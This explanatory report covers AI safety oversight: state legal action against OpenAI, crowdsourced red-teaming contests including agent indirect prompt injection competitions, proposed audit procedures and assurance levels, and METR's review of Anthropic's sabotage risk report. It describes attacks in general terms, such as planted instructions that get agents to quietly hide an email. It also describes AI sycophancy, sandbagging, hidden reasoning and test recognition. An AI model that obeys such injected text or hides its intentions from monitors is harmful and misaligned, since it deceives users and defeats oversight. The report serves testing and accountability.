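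An auditor can also check the wrong thing, even in an up-to-date audit. An auditor who checked only whether OpenAI had followed its own procedures would probably have passed the GPT-4o update, since those procedures included no test for sycophancy. This is why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria. An auditor who interviewed the expert testers might also have heard their doubts, but it is unclear whether the auditor would have given those doubts more weight than OpenAI did.

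The risk of false comfort is a serious objection to vague or narrow audits, but a weaker reason to have no audits. Without audits, the public would have only the company's own assurances, which can also be out of date or address the wrong question.

### The attorneys general's request and what followed

In the December 2025 letter, attorneys general formally asked for outside checks on AI companies. The attorneys general of Pennsylvania, New Jersey, West Virginia and Massachusetts led the bipartisan group of 42 signatories, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). The group listed sixteen changes and asked the companies to commit to them by 16 January 2026.

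One of the sixteen measures the attorneys general wanted was outside scrutiny of the companies. Companies would submit their models to independent third-party audits that state and federal regulators could review, and would share regular child safety assessments with auditors and regulators. Academics and civil society groups would be free to test systems before release without retaliation, and to publish the results without the company's approval.

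The request did not specify what standard auditors should apply, how much access they should have or who should pay them. It also called for audits of "models", although many of the harms in the letter involved product features, such as how a companion app handles a child's account. The letter could not compel anyone to act, though its signatories warned that companies without adequate safeguards might be breaking existing state laws.

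State officials have since turned to investigations and lawsuits. In June 2026, a coalition of states served OpenAI with a subpoena. *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the subpoena covered sycophancy, user engagement and the treatment of minors, among other subjects. OpenAI said it was cooperating (Ghaffary and Larson, 2026, *OpenAI under investigation by coalition of US state attorneys general*). Earlier that month, Florida had sued the company, accusing it of ignoring safety warnings.

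After OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company's systems, fifteen states demanded in August that OpenAI stop the testing that led to the breach until it could show that such testing was safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Someone would have to judge whether OpenAI had shown this, and advocates of auditing want a third party to do so.

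The attorneys general of five of the eight states that sued on 14 October had signed the December letter. The states allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing safety testing and failing to protect minors. Zweifel-Keegan and Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* lists civil penalties, the deletion of data, and court orders against misleading claims or risky testing as remedies, but not audits. OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and that it would keep improving its protections. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that California, which had not signed the letter, also sued in November over allegedly deceptive safety claims.

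If the states win, false statements about safety will become more expensive. That could encourage companies to have their claims verified before publishing them. Companies might also make fewer and vaguer claims, leaving auditors less to verify.

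## How crowdsourced red teaming works and what it has found

The largest public tests of chatbots so far have been contests. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, 2,244 people tried to make eight language models misbehave. Later contests have moved online, added Asian languages and tested AI agents, programs that use tools to carry out tasks for a user. Participants have made more than two million recorded attempts. The published success rates are easy to misread because they depend on who took part, what they could win and what the organisers counted as an attempt.

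### From recruitment to publication

Organisers first decide who may take part. The 2023 contest was open to anyone at the conference, and about 2,500 people queued before the doors opened, according to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*. SeedAI, one of the organisers, also flew in 220 students from 18 states. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, ran a 2026 contest by invitation. According to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), institutes in 14 countries each nominated five people who spoke English and a regional language, including linguists and sociologists as well as programmers. Inviting participants draws fewer people than an open contest but lets organisers ensure that particular languages, such as Khmer, are covered.

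The organisers then have to turn a broad worry into a task that someone can mark. In 2023, one of the 21 tasks tested privacy by having participants try to make the model reveal a hidden credit card number. In others, they had to make a model get its sums wrong, invent a US law or claim to be a licensed therapist. The credit card task is easy to mark because judges only have to check whether the number appears, but they may well disagree about whether a reply is defamatory. Singapore's 2026 contest used only "capture the flag" tasks, in which participants try to extract a secret piece of text. Such tasks are quick to mark, but they mostly test whether a system leaks information, and few of the harms in the letter from the attorneys general were leaks.

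Participants usually type into a web page that records every message. Time limits vary widely. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that people in the 2023 contest had 50 minutes for the 21 tasks, or less than two and a half minutes each. *Gen AI Red Team Challenge* sets 25-minute sessions for a contest run by GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. Singapore's contest lasted three hours, and an online competition in 2025 lasted a month. Participants in short contests are more likely to find failures that appear within a few messages.

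Participants who think they have succeeded submit the conversation for judging. GSMA requires two of three judges to approve a submission. Larger contests use software, because people can't read tens of thousands of submissions quickly. Under *DEF CON 33*, the rules for a 2025 contest run by the AI red-teaming company Gray Swan, an automatic grader would judge each submission immediately, and participants could later appeal to human experts.

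Successful submissions usually earn points or money. In Singapore, each task lost value as more people solved it, which rewarded speed. At DEF CON 2025, where participants needed stickers to get access, Gray Swan judged speed prizes unfair and instead offered four $250 prizes for quality and creativity.

After the contest, the organisers remove duplicate attacks, pass the results to the developers and decide how much is safe to publish. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports on one such competition. The researchers gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on openly available ones, and gave the British and American government institutes the full data. They published 95 attacks on a single open model, none of which had worked on any closed model.

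Results can take months to publish, and the companies may have changed their systems by then. The full report on the 2023 contest came out almost eight months after the event, the report on Singapore's 2026 contest took five months, and the paper about DEF CON 2024 took about two months.

### DEF CON in 2023 and 2024

Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and four other companies provided the models for the 2023 contest, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. The exact number of messages was 164,208, including the models' replies, so the participants wrote about 82,000. They held 17,469 conversations and submitted 6,384 of them. The judges accepted 2,702 of those submissions, or 42%, although the organisers' slides give the acceptance rate as 45.39%.

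The organisers published their full account, a transparency report, in April 2024, and *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024) covered it on 3 April. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* gives the success rates by task. (It gives 2,702 as the number of submissions, but the slides show that this was the number accepted.) Judges accepted 76% of submissions that claimed faulty maths, 61% that claimed invented geography and 45% that claimed false statements about the law. Participants succeeded much less often in getting a model to excuse human rights violations (20%) or to call some groups of people less valuable than others (24%), and one well-known trick failed in all 580 attempts.

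The most interesting failures hardly required an attacker, because the models often accepted a mistaken claim in a question and elaborated on it. One participant asked about the economic effects of Qatar being the world's biggest iron producer, which it isn't, and the chatbot discussed the country's large reserves of ore. Someone who was confused about Qatar could have got the same answer. Rumman Chowdhury, a co-author of the transparency report, concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate hacks and more about chatbots that confirm people's misconceptions. A year later OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o without having tested for sycophancy. Chowdhury's warning was broadly right, although accepting a false premise isn't quite the same fault as flattery.

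The contest could not show which company's model was safest. The report's executive summary, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), says that the data did not label outputs by company. The systems also weren't equivalent, since some companies provided research models with little safety training and others provided models with extra safety layers. The summary describes the analysis as independent, but some of its authors worked at Cohere and Google, and the companies received the report in advance for review.

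In 2024 the AI Village, the volunteer group that hosts these events at DEF CON, announced in *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* that participants would prepare "real model evaluations" instead of the single examples of bad behaviour the earlier contest had asked for. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) called the new event "less flashy and more procedural".

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a red-teaming exercise on OLMo, a language model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, together with a filter called WildGuard. The institute published documentation with deliberately ambitious claims about what the model and filter could do. Participants had to find a flaw, defined as unexpected behaviour outside the documented purpose and scope, and write a report with evidence. A panel from the institute and its safety partner judged whether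 each reported flaw was important, supported by the evidence and in contradiction with the documentation. In two days, 495 participants filed 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

The new rules required evidence of systematic flaws, but most participants were used to looking for single exploits. If the documentation claims that a filter blocks 95% of harmful requests, one request that gets through is consistent with that claim, but 30 failures in a fair sample of 100 are not. The panel sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because they demonstrated a known type of failure rather than a systematic flaw.

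Some reports led to changes in the documentation before the event ended. One participant with a background in policy research noticed that OLMo's stated purpose was broad enough to include legal advice. OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented, so the institute added a statement that the model was not intended for that use. While processing reports, the panel also discovered that the organisers had connected WildGuard to OLMo with a more permissive setting than expected. When the filter detected a harmful request, it instructed the model to refuse but did not guarantee a refusal. Testing the model and the filter separately would not have revealed this problem.

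The method depends on a developer who is willing to make claims and pay people to refute them.

The AI Village later acknowledged that developers had trouble using the findings from its earlier contests at scale because of their formats, so its 2025 event asked people to improve evaluations. In *HalCTF*, its contest for DEF CON 2026, small teams build autonomous agents that compete at hacking tasks, and the contest doesn't include chatbot testing.

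### National and multilingual contests

Governments adopted the format too. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* describes the design of three exercises from late 2024, though it reports few results. The first was part of a NIST pilot called ARIA (Assessing the Risks and Impacts of AI). Any adult living in the United States could enrol online, and 457 people did. They tested three language models in everyday roles, trying to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser get its facts wrong, and a film and television assistant reveal spoilers. The spoilers were presumably a harmless stand-in for information that a system should withhold.

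The organisers used this open contest to select people for a smaller one. They formed two teams from the 30 highest scorers, who tested office software from four suppliers at a security conference in October 2024. The teams looked for six types of harm and judged whether a NIST list of AI risks was a useful guide for testers.

Singapore's first contest, in November 2024, involved nine countries and languages and tested for stereotypes and other bias. The *Event Report* (2024) from the University of Tokyo, one of the partner institutes, explains that the contest was held because most red teaming focuses on the West, and content that is harmful in one culture may not be in another.

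In the second contest, in January 2026, participants looked for leaks of private data. IMDA reports more than 80 participants, though it names 68 in its acknowledgements. Participants attempted seven tasks in English and the same seven in a regional language such as Thai, Burmese or Hindi. Everyone solved at least one task in each language, but only six people solved them all.

IMDA sorted the attacks into four types and compared their success rates. Three types succeeded more often in regional languages than in English. For one of these, the rates were 53% in regional languages and 22% in English, but for another they differed by only one percentage point. The fourth type, which exploited social and cultural norms, succeeded more often in English (38%) than in the regional languages (26%). An earlier summary, IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026), reports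 that participants needed over an hour and 58 techniques to succeed in English but succeeded instantly in Khmer.

These results support IMDA's advice not to rely on safeguards that developers have tested only in English. They do not show how much riskier popular chatbots are in other languages, because the targets were simulated applications that ran on two openly available models. Participants who had solved a task in one language also had a head start when they met it in another.

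Two other observations don't depend much on the exact rates. The same message sometimes produced a leak and sometimes a refusal. Vietnamese participants quickly found an approach that worked in their own language but not nearly as well in Malay, so a company can't assume that a test in one Asian language covers the others.

### Competitions against AI agents

The contests with the most attempts have targeted agents. A chatbot that only talks can give a bad answer, but an agent can also send an email or spend money. Agents read material written by strangers, such as emails and web pages, where an attacker can hide instructions. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection.

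*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition that Gray Swan ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Sponsors included the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 models in 44 simulated settings. Software judged each submission first, and Gray Swan reports that staff from the institute reviewed all the appeals. More than 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least once on every type of forbidden behaviour. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27% of sessions, compared with 6% for attacks through the chat window.

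In March 2026, Dziemian and colleagues reported a smaller competition that used only indirect attacks. Over about three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and gave the user no sign of it. For instance, an assistant that checks for urgent emails might mark a notice about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

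Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model's score on a difficult science test did not reliably predict how well it resisted attack. Attacks succeeded least often against agents in coding scenarios, at 2.5%, compared with 4.8% for agents that used other tools. The coding scenarios drew on records of real work, so the more artificial scenarios may have made the agents look weaker than they are. The participants also knew more than most real attackers would, since they could see the conversation they were trying to disrupt.

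### What counts as an attempt

An attack success rate depends on which denominator the organisers choose. In the 2026 competition, a "chat" was one try at an attack. The participant saw the agent's response and could then submit it for judging or try again. After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes, so the success rate was 3.2% per chat or 12.8% per submission. They report the rate per chat, but a company's critic could accurately quote the higher figure.

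Other contests allow similar choices. Most of the percentages below come from dividing the published totals.

| Contest | Successes | Denominator | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON 2023 | 2,702 | 6,384 submissions | 42.3% |
| DEF CON 2023 | 2,702 | 17,469 conversations | 15.5% |
| DEF CON 2023 | 2,702 | about 82,000 participant messages | 3.3% |
| Agent competition, 2025 | over 62,000 | user sessions | 12.7% |
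| Agent competition, 2025 | over 62,000 | about 1.8 million attempts | 3.4% |
| Agent competition, reported 2026 | 8,648 | 67,634 submissions | 12.8% |
| Agent competition, reported 2026 | 8,648 | 271,588 chats | 3.2% |

Most of the difference between the 42.3% from 2023 and the 3.2% from 2026 comes from the denominator, so it doesn't mean that AI systems became thirteen times harder to attack. The three figures near 3% aren't evidence that nothing changed either, because the models, the tasks and the definition of success were all different.

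The rate per submission depends partly on how selective participants are about what they submit. Suppose two people each make 100 attempts, of which five succeed. One submits only the ten most promising, including all five successes, and has a 50% success rate. The other submits 50, also including all five, and has a 10% rate, although the model resisted both equally well. The rate per chat avoids this problem, but it counts a success that the participant didn't notice as a failure, because only submitted chats were judged.

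A low success rate per attempt is also less reassuring if attackers can keep trying. At 0.5% per attempt, 200 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success.

In practice, the chance of success varies by scenario. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and never in the other 24, so persistence works in some situations and may be useless in others. The share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded, 35% for this model, is often more informative to a defender than the 0.5% success rate. But that share can rise and not fall as people make more attempts, so it should be reported with the number of attempts.

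Dziemian and colleagues also took 2,679 successful attacks from the competition and ran them again on all the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed against 45% of these, compared with 8.5% of all attempts in the contest. The rate was higher because the second test used only attacks that had already worked on at least one model.

Because a contest is not a random sample of conversations, these rates do not measure how often a failure occurs in ordinary use, and the rule of three does not apply to them.

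### How the contest shapes the result

Prizes influence which faults people look for. At DEF CON 2024, many participants submitted single prompts that got round the filter, and the panel kept rejecting them. To keep people interested, the panel introduced a $50 reward for interesting single prompts alongside $500 for systematic flaws. Participants then submitted so many single prompts that the panel withdrew the smaller reward for this type of attack at the end of the first day. The model was the same throughout, but the number and type of reported failures changed with the rewards. One security engineer, however, began with single prompts, learned to document general failures and left with $2,350. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early payments.

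Rewarding people for the number of successful attacks, as the 2025 agent competition did, also encourages them to repeat a successful attack with small changes. Removing duplicates may not solve this. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact copies of an attack on the same model and scenario, but this leaves copies that differ by one word. They found one family of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. It is hard to say whether this is one discovery or 63, because a developer who wants to fix the fault would probably count it once, while one who wants to know how widely it occurs needs to see every scenario.

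Skill matters at least as much. The three winners in 2023 had 58 of their 72 submissions accepted, or 81%, about twice the overall rate. Beginners can also do well. Michigan Public (2023) reported on a man who had never used AI before and briefly topped the scoreboard. But in the 2026 competition, a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of attack that worked across several scenarios, and four of them each came from a single person, so the models might have looked safer if those four people had not taken part.

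The published margins of error don't capture this. For agents that used tools, Dziemian and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 4.68% to 4.96%. This narrow range can reflect chance variation across a very large number of attempts, but a different group of 464 people could easily have produced a rate outside it.

Immediate feedback lets people improve their attacks as they go, which makes a contest more realistic if real attackers can also see whether they succeeded. But it is unfair to models that join late. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 competition near the end, and the organisers warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it, presumably because participants had already learned what worked.

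Participants also choose where to spend their time. In 2023 they held 2,350 conversations about the hidden credit card number and only 191 about whether a model overcorrects for bias. The overall acceptance rate therefore depends heavily on which tasks people liked. Models can also receive unequal attention for reasons as trivial as their position in a menu. GSMA requires participants to rotate through all the models. Dziemian and colleagues gave the models random false names, different for each participant, and sorted the menu by those names so that no model was always first. Most models then faced 130 to 160 people, and attack success rates were not clearly higher for models with more attackers.

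Finally, judges make mistakes, which distort the safest models' results most. Suppose two models each receive 3,000 submissions, and 30 truly succeed against the strong model and 1,000 against the weak one. A judge who wrongly accepts 1% of the failures adds about 30 false successes to the strong model's total, doubling it, but only 20 to the weak model's. The weak model then appears 17 times as vulnerable as the strong one, instead of 33 times.

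In most scenarios of the 2026 competition, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, a result that is hard to dispute. An AI judge then scored the agent's reply from 0 to 10 on points such as whether it hid the action from the user, and each score had to pass a threshold of 7. The organisers chose this threshold from experience with earlier contests and did not test it on the new data. Human judges also faced difficulties, as the panel at DEF CON 2024 found that whether a reply was harmful could depend on why the user wanted it, and that some content is taboo in one country and celebrated in another.

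Each attack in the 2026 competition also ran only once per model. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same models, many failed. Some attacks that failed the first time would presumably have succeeded on a second try.

### What a crowd can add

The AI Village argues that a large, creative crowd finds problems better than a few experts. The contests don't test this directly, since none gave a small expert team the same systems and amount of time. The results from 2026 suggest a different benefit. If a few people make most of the important discoveries, and nobody knows beforehand who they are, an open contest is a good way to find those people. The organisers of the NIST pilot used their contest this way, picking testers for the second exercise from its highest scorers.

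Variety among participants matters more for failures that take particular knowledge to find. A team of English-speaking engineers could not have tested the Khmer version of an application. At DEF CON 2024, most of the hackers concentrated on the filter, while the policy researcher asked about legal advice. Recruiting only at a hacker conference will mainly uncover the failures that hackers think to test for. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), which draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public events, treats the choice of participants as a question of method.

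Contests can also compare companies, which a company's own testers seldom do in public. The 2023 contest failed to do this, but the 2026 competition gave 13 models similar tasks under false names. Attacks transferred unevenly between models. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of the selected attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who tests a model only with attacks that beat weak models may therefore overestimate its security.

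The ranking compares models rather than the products people use, because Dziemian and colleagues asked companies to switch off the filters around their models. Anthropic, whose model came first, proposed the competition and was one of several companies that helped design the scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues do not name Google, whose model came last, among those companies. The false names and automatic checks make favouritism in the scoring unlikely, but the scenarios may still have happened to suit the companies that helped write them. When the organisers ran the 2,679 selected attacks on Google's newer Gemini 3 Pro, 16% succeeded, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

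*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* makes the broader argument that public contests let people outside the AI companies influence what testers look for. In most contests so far, however, organisers, governments and sponsoring companies wrote the tasks, and the public chose only how to attack. DEF CON 2024 gave participants the most freedom, since they could challenge anything in the documentation. One participant raised a problem with legal advice, which nobody had set as a task.

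## How an audit is carried out, from scope to published opinion

Unlike a red-teaming contest, an audit has to end in an opinion, and the value of that opinion depends on how the auditor reached it. AI auditing has no settled procedure, but Brundage and colleagues propose one that borrows from older kinds of auditing. An auditor could use it, for example, to check a company's claim that its chatbot handles conversations about self-harm safely.

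### Claims, scope and access

The auditor first needs claims that evidence could prove wrong. Suppose the company, when pressed for details, makes four:

1. The chatbot shows a crisis line whenever a user states an intention to self-harm.
2. In the company's own test of 1,000 conversations about self-harm, 1% of the replies fell short of its standards.
3. Staff read every conversation flagged for self-harm within an hour.
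4. No update goes live until it has passed that test.

The auditor then writes down what evidence would confirm or refute each claim. Brundage and colleagues recommend doing this before seeing any results, as scientists do when they pre-register a study, because an auditor who has seen the score may be tempted to adjust the pass mark. Because the first claim contains the word "whenever", one missing crisis line refutes it. The auditor may also decide in advance to report how often the line is missing, which readers will probably care about more.

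A contract fixes the audit's scope, meaning the products, risks and period it covers. Companies like a narrow scope because it limits cost and surprises. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to widen the scope during the audit, since some problems only become visible then. For example, an auditor who hears in an interview that another team runs a version of the chatbot for schools should be free to examine it.

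Anyone with an account can test the first of the four claims, but the other three require the company's test files, the times at which staff opened alerts, and the records of past releases. If the company refuses to provide something without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to treat the refusal as evidence against the company, as financial auditors may.

### Tests, records and interviews

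To test the first claim, the auditor writes new conversations and keeps them secret from the company, which could otherwise train the model to pass. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to look at, keep or train on an auditor's test material without consent. They also suggest hiding distinctive "canary" data in the material. If a later model can reproduce the canary, the company has probably trained on the test.

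For the second claim, the auditor repeats part of the company's own test. Suppose the auditor reruns 200 of the 1,000 conversations and finds eight bad replies. If the true rate were 1%, the auditor would expect about two, and would see eight or more in only about one in a thousand samples. Something is wrong with the company's figure, but the company may not have been dishonest. Its graders may have been more lenient, or the model may have changed since. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a faithful repetition needs a nearly identical model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, which are often hard to get. It adds that a model's answers vary from run to run anyway. Assessors therefore tend to repeat only the results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

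The auditor has to review the design of the test as well as rerun it, because a rerun can exactly reproduce a useless result. If the 1,000 conversations all begin with an explicit statement of intent, for example, the auditor learns little about users who only hint at it. The Forum warns that a design review can't replace the rerun, because it won't catch mistakes made while running the test.

To check the third claim, the auditor needs records. Suppose the system flagged 5,000 conversations last month and the auditor checks how quickly staff opened a random sample of 60. If staff opened all 60 within an hour, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 5% on the share opened late, or 250 conversations. That is good evidence that staff usually respond in time, but it doesn't establish that they always do.

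Auditors can use both records and interviews to check the fourth claim. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to read release checklists, logs of concerns that staff raised, and records of decisions, and then to ask people in several departments how decisions are made in practice. For example, the checklists might show that the chatbot passed a self-harm test at every update, but an engineer might explain that nobody counts a change to the chatbot's instructions as an update, so those changes might go untested.

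An audit is wasted if the auditor examines software that differs from the public product, such as a test copy with stricter filters. As a rough check, the auditor can send the same messages to both versions many times and compare the statistical patterns of the answers. A mismatch doesn't prove deceit. Brundage and colleagues report that providers sometimes switch to weaker or compressed models without notice when their servers are overloaded, and that updates can arrive in the middle of an evaluation.

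### The opinion and its expiry

Before publication, the company reads a draft and can correct factual errors. It might point out, for example, that some of the alerts the draft counts as late were the company's own drills. The company can also use this stage to press for a softer conclusion, so Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to document its responses to the company's comments and, where appropriate, include them in the final record. An arbitrator could settle any remaining disagreement.

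The report then states the scope and anything the auditor left out, the level of assurance, the conclusions, the reasons for them and any recommendations. The company's board gets the full text. The public may get a summary, with the auditor's confirmation that it is fair.

The auditor might conclude that the chatbot company's first claim is false, because the crisis line was missing from ten of 2,000 test conversations in English. The auditor might also find that the failure rate in the company's own test was closer to 4% than 1%, and that staff opened at least 95% of alerts on time, with the usual statistical confidence. The fourth claim might hold for updates to the model but not for changes to its instructions, and the auditor would report having taken the company's word that its list of updates was complete. A regulator could act on this opinion, though it is less satisfying than a verdict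 of "safe" or "unsafe".

The opinion also needs conditions for when it lapses. Brundage and colleagues want it to include the model version, the safety settings, the channel through which people reach the product, and the changes that would require a new review. They acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large such a change must be. Counting every reworded instruction would make the opinion lapse almost at once, but counting only new models would leave it in force even after a filter was removed. They propose matching the checks to the pace of change, with a thorough review of management once or twice a year, an extra review after a major release or serious incident, and automated monitoring of the chatbot's behaviour in between.

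### Right about a part, wrong about the whole

An auditor who does all of this well can still make an abstraction error, which means judging the whole company from one part. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this happens.

The auditor may look only at the company's best-behaved product, a problem Brundage and colleagues call portfolio blindness. AI companies run many versions of their models, including previews for partners, custom versions for particular customers and internal tools. For example, the public chatbot may always show a crisis line, while a version adapted for a tutoring firm lacks the filter that inserts it. The audit of the public chatbot would be correct, but a parent who assumed its findings applied to all the company's products would be wrong about the tutor.

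Configuration drift means that the system's settings differ from those the auditor saw, even though the model is the same. Suppose users complain that the crisis line appears when they discuss a sad novel, and the company makes the filter less sensitive, or the company saves money by sending night-time conversations to a cheaper model. Either change could invalidate the audit, even though the company hasn't retrained the audited model. Such changes can happen quickly, as when OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions within days of the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

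A chatbot can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. For example, it might have a memory feature that accurately records what users like, and a model that responds well to people in distress and respects their preferences. Suppose a user says that crisis lines annoy him. The memory feature stores this, and weeks later, when he is in danger, the model leaves out a crisis line number. Auditors who tested the memory feature and the model separately would find nothing wrong.

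The fourth error is to judge a company's security by its product. The chatbot may have secure logins, usage limits and good monitoring for abuse, while the servers that store the model's weights are poorly protected. A thief who copies the weights can run the chatbot without any of its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues call this a boundary mismatch and report that thieves have taken AI research secrets from at least two leading companies.

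They propose auditing the whole company, including its computing hardware, management, models and products. This would catch more of these errors, but it would cost far more than an audit of one product. A narrow audit is still useful if its conclusion is equally narrow. An opinion on "the public app in March" would not be wrong in any of the four cases above, though the company may shorten it to "independently audited" in its advertising.

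### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The level describes confidence in an audit's conclusion, not the quality of the company, so a very thorough audit could find that a company's safeguards are terrible. The estimates of readiness date from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Outputs of several model versions, with word probabilities and written reasoning; option to switch off filters; a few internal documents | Tests for dangerous capabilities; limited red teaming; document review; interviews with key staff | Available, with early pilots complete |
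| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; option to remove all safeguards; some training data and logs; safety documents, decision records and past incidents; staff in several departments | Repeating a sample of company tests; extensive red teaming; checking for deliberate underperformance by the model; matching the audited model to the deployed one | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
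| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; detailed computing records; any relevant employee, process or decision | Automated monitoring of models and computing use; study of model internals; review of major decisions as they happen | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several independent teams; tamper-evident records; short-notice inspections | Hardware checks, including taking sample chips apart; unannounced inspections; rewards for whistleblowers; attacks on the verification system itself | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

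At AAL-1, an auditor can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, basic failures of safeguards, and glaring contradictions between a company's policies and its documents. The auditor mostly believes what the company says. If the company writes in its manual that staff read alerts within an hour, but nobody does, the auditor will probably miss it.

An AAL-2 auditor would have a good chance of noticing, because the auditor compares policy with practice in the areas sampled. The auditor can also find carelessness and selective reporting of test results at this level, but still has to assume that the sampled areas are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

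AAL-3 requires much less of that trust. Auditors with continuous access could detect most concealment and any major undisclosed training run. They could still miss a deception if someone had compromised the monitoring itself or if several parties had colluded. AAL-4 would cover those cases, as well as small hidden training runs and secret copies of a system without safeguards. Brundage and colleagues compare it to the verification of arms control treaties and suggest that the United States and China might one day use it to check each other's compliance. A wholly new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in the cryptography could still defeat it.

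They guess, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the two highest levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The dates for the higher levels look optimistic, since the paper calls AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible with current methods.

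Much of the extra effort at AAL-3 and AAL-4 goes into finding hidden models and hidden computing. This matters a great deal if a company might secretly build something dangerous, but it does less to establish whether a chatbot responds well to a suicidal teenager. A random sample of real conversations would help more. None of the AAL levels specifically includes one, though an AAL-3 auditor could presumably ask for it.

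### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

The non-profit METR's independent review of an Anthropic risk report shows how much of this procedure an outside reviewer could carry out in 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by undermining safety research or copying themselves out of the company's control. They found the risk very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report with METR's review and an internal one. Sabotage is far removed from most everyday chatbot harms, but METR documented its work in unusual detail.

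Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report rested on three claims about Claude Opus 4: that it made too many mistakes to carry out very complex tasks reliably, that it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the official review began on 20 August 2025 and ended with publication on 28 October. METR read the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the internal evidence behind an earlier decision about its capabilities. Anthropic also allowed METR to talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model.

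METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its own assessment would depend on. One was that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability. Another was that nobody knew of a reason the model's chain of thought, the text it produces while working towards an answer, would look misleadingly innocent. Anthropic's monitoring relied partly on reading this text. A model penalised in training for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down while still having them.

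Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This is perhaps the best evidence in this case for outside review. METR exposed the problem without running a test, by asking a precise question and then asking for more detail. Nothing suggests that Anthropic's first answer was dishonest.

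The exchange of drafts also shortened METR's list of issues, from six significant and 17 minor in an earlier version of its review to three and nine in the final one. METR still thought that the model might conceal bad intentions without having to reason about it in writing, and that Anthropic was too confident that the model hadn't recognised its tests as tests. It also objected that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of certain kinds of sabotage. Even so, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1, was low, partly because the models weren't capable enough.

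METR also compared the public report with the full one and found the redactions reasonable. Readers can't check this because they don't have access to the full report.

METR couldn't confirm Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, though these estimates mattered to its conclusion. To catch misrepresentations, it had planned to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's checklist answers, but it had interviewed only one by publication. That person's account contained no substantial inconsistencies. METR also couldn't publish the checklist answers. Under a non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication but made no changes.

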